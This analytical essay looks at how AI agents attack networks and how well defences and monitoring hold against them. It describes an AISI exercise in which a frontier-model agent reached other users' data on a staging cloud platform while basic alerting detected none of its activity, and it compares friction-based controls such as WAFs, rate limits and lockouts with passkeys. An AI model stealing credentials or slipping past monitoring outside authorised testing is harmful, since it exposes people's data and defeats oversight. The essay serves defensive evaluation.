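AISI has also tested agents against real monitoring. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access, so it had no perimeter to get through. Its goals included reaching other researchers' data and stealing credentials. One model found a five-step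 attack that gave an ordinary user access to other people's work, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The staging copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each host, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials, which in Amazon's cloud means taking on another identity's permissions.

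Both systems were monitoring the same environment, so the difference between their results is unlikely to come from the agent being stealthier or luckier in one run. A tester with only the basic system would have recorded the attack as completely undetected. AISI doesn't report how much the advanced system missed, or whether its first alert came before the agent reached the data, so we can't tell from this exercise whether a security team would have stopped the attack in time.

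### Does friction weaken while closed paths hold?

Many controls work mainly by making an attack tedious. A person who has to rewrite the same request for the fiftieth time may look for an easier victim, but an AI agent doesn't get bored and costs little to run. Protection that relies on tedium should therefore weaken as models become more capable and less expensive. A control that closes an attack path completely should still hold, because repeated attempts can't make the attack work.

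Reports of recent attacks fit the first half of this argument. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used common tools to exploit known flaws, but the speed, persistence and cost of their attacks had changed.

Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* summarises a Cloud Security Alliance briefing that draws on a meeting of more than 800 security chiefs, incident responders and other specialists. It says that routes once too tedious for human attackers have become practical for AI agents. Fastly sells a WAF and benefits from such warnings, but a WAF wouldn't cover several of the entry points it lists, such as forgotten systems and keys leaked in public code. It also cites FBI reports of intrusions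 that reached privileged access in under three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, which is at least consistent with Haigh's view that many real networks are weaker.

None of these reports compares attacks with a control on and off, but Zero Energy gives some idea of how fast persistence is getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's and took 64% less time, although OpenAI released the two models about ten weeks apart. If a new control had multiplied the attacker's costs by 2.5, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost $420 per run, about as much as GPT-6 Astra cost without that control.

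But not all friction becomes easier to overcome in this way. Rewriting an attack to get past a WAF takes tokens and ingenuity, and a better model needs less of both. A rate limit slows the attacker down, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that delay. A better model can shorten the attack only by making fewer requests, perhaps because it infers the address of a hidden page from the names of other pages.

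The effectiveness of lockout may depend even less on the model's ability. A delay that doubles after every failed login is equally long for strong and weak models. A strong model might guess a password based on a pet's name sooner than a simple script would, but it has no advantage in guessing a random password.

Friction can also make attackers easier to detect, because a blocked agent tends to try again, and repeated attempts were among the signs that AISI's advanced monitoring detected. If models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, a control that forces retries could remain useful wherever someone acts on the alerts. Nobody acted on alerts in the Zero Energy range, so it tested friction under the conditions where it helps least.

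The other half of the argument, that closed paths hold, is true by definition, but testers can only observe that no agent has got through a path yet, not that it is closed. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never got through and the Astra models always did. ExploitGym's memory protections stopped four models completely but not Claude Mythos Preview. A tester who had only the weaker models would probably have counted some of those paths as closed.

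Zero Energy is an imperfect example because a router error left that path open. But AISI's own review missed the error, and such mistakes are a common reason that networks have open paths that everyone believes are closed.

How a defence works can be better evidence that a path is closed than a list of failed attacks. Passkeys, for example, are tied to the genuine site's address, so making a fake page more persuasive doesn't help the attacker. Unless the browser or the passkey software has a flaw, a stronger model will fail here for the same reason as a weak one. However, it may be better at finding one of the routes that passkeys leave open.

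So the argument seems right about WAFs, at least for attacks that an agent can rewrite, but weaker for controls that make attackers wait. Haigh mostly advises organisations to remove attack routes by taking unneeded services off the internet, patching flaws within hours, and using passkeys where possible and other MFA elsewhere. He also recommends continuous monitoring, and acknowledges that none of this advice is new.

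### Model, budget and date

The same defence can have a large measured effect on one model and a tiny effect on another, even if it makes the attack equally harder for both. Suppose a control divides the odds of success by four, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

| Attacker | Success, control off | Success, control on | Drop in points | Share of successes kept |
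|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 1.3% | 3.7 | 26% |
| Middling model | 50% | 20% | 30 | 40% |
| Strong model | 98% | 92.5% | 5.5 | 94% |

The control looks most useful against the middling model if the tester reports the drop in success rate in percentage points, and against the weak model if the tester reports the share of successes that remain. It looks nearly useless against the strong model on both measures. Real models may not follow this pattern, but a result like "the WAF cuts success by 30 points" means little without the model's name and version. The report should also state whether the provider's safeguards were on, since AISI's results come from models with cyber safeguards disabled.

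The budget can change the result just as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so it would have scored 0 out of 12 under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. A 24-hour limit would have left GPT-6 Astra with at most five successes in 11 runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept at least six of its 12.

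An effect size also needs a date because vendors update their rules, administrators install patches, and attackers publish new ways around defences. A test on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 would have represented the strongest attackers for only about two months. It could remain a fair guide to less capable attackers for longer, provided the defences stayed the same.

Results on leading models may also show what cheaper models will be able to do later. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the leading models by four to six months, and expects models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra to be openly available during 2027. Safeguards on OpenAI's service would not restrain someone running such a model. Attacks might also become cheaper. At the rate AISI reported for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the 73.1 million tokens in Astra's median run would cost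 about 87 cents instead of $168, although a model that could use those tokens equally well would probably cost more than DeepSeek V4-Pro.
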